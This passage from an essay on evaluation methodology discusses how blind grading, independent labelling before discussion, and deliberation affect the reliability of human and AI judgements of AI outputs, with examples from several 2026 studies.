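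Neither label could have anchored the physicians, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But only one physician reviewed each item, and their mistakes would have gone unnoticed. Choosing disputed items saved physician time but excluded items on which both labels made the same mistake. In an earlier check, one physician reviewed seven suspect labels with the model's criticisms in view. Comparing the two checks can't show what blinding changed, because their items and questions differed.

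Blinding is more dependable when the grading form leaves out the information than when graders must avoid looking at it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled changes in a language model's answers without knowing which experimental condition they were reading. One worked from a form that left out both the condition's name and the result of an automatic filter.

*Human-in-the-Loop Benchmarking of Heterogeneous LLMs for Automated Competency Assessment* (2026) hid LLM scores from two experts marking students' mathematics. As the paper states, this ensured that the scores did not influence them, but it doesn't show that they would have marked differently if they had seen the scores. None of these evaluations had a comparison group that graded the same items and could see the hidden information, so none measured the effect of its precautions.

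### Independent grades before discussion

Several evaluations also keep graders apart until they have recorded their own judgements. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of AI research reports, ten annotators with PhD-level expertise applied rubrics to 12 reports. Two annotators labelled each of the 3,695 judgements without seeing their colleagues' labels or the LLM judges' verdicts, and a third settled disagreements. The reported kappa of 0.841 was calculated from the labels before disagreements were settled, so it measures independent agreement.

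*MetaRigor* (2026), a system that automates meta-analysis, used discussion more sparingly. Two reviewers independently scored manuscripts on seven criteria from 0 to 4, without knowing which system had written each one. They discussed a criterion only if their scores differed by more than 0.4 points, and the discussion could not change their other scores. This saves time and limits the influence of a more forceful colleague, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both reviewers make, because similar scores don't trigger a discussion.

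Neither procedure shows whether discussion makes grades more accurate. A study can test this by collecting private grades before and after a discussion, if the correct answers are known. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used this design with groups of three AI models that rated papers. The models' private ratings became more accurate after discussion, and on average a group's consensus was more accurate than the mean of its opening ratings. Human experts might respond differently, particularly when one of them is senior. A control group that rated the papers twice without discussing them would show how much of the improvement came from a second look.

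### Blind grading and real use

A study of how often a medication system is right needs blind grading, because the clinician's grade has to be independent of the system's recommendation. Blind grading doesn't represent deployment, where she will see the recommendation before she decides. That is a sound objection if the aim is to learn how well the clinician and the system work together. Random assignment to blind or shown grading can answer both questions, provided that the researchers have a reliable answer key.

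Blind grading can also use realistic tasks. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, had 35 attorney editors write 3,035 requests that reflected how they would use a language model in their daily work. The attorneys then compared two anonymised answers to each request, shown in random order. Thomson's specialist legal tools, which its competitors lacked, may still have made its answers recognisable. A preference between two answers also doesn't show whether an attorney would notice a mistake in an answer she was about to use.

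Researchers can adjust the results of a two-by-two experiment for how often the judge is right in real use. With the invented effects of +10 and −20 points, showing the verdicts would raise accuracy by 8.5 points if the judge was right 95% of the time, but lower it by 2 points if the judge was right only 60% of the time. This calculation assumes that experts treat a verdict the same way however often the judge is wrong. They may check less carefully when mistakes are rare, so an experiment in which half the verdicts are wrong could underestimate how readily experts accept a mistaken verdict in practice.
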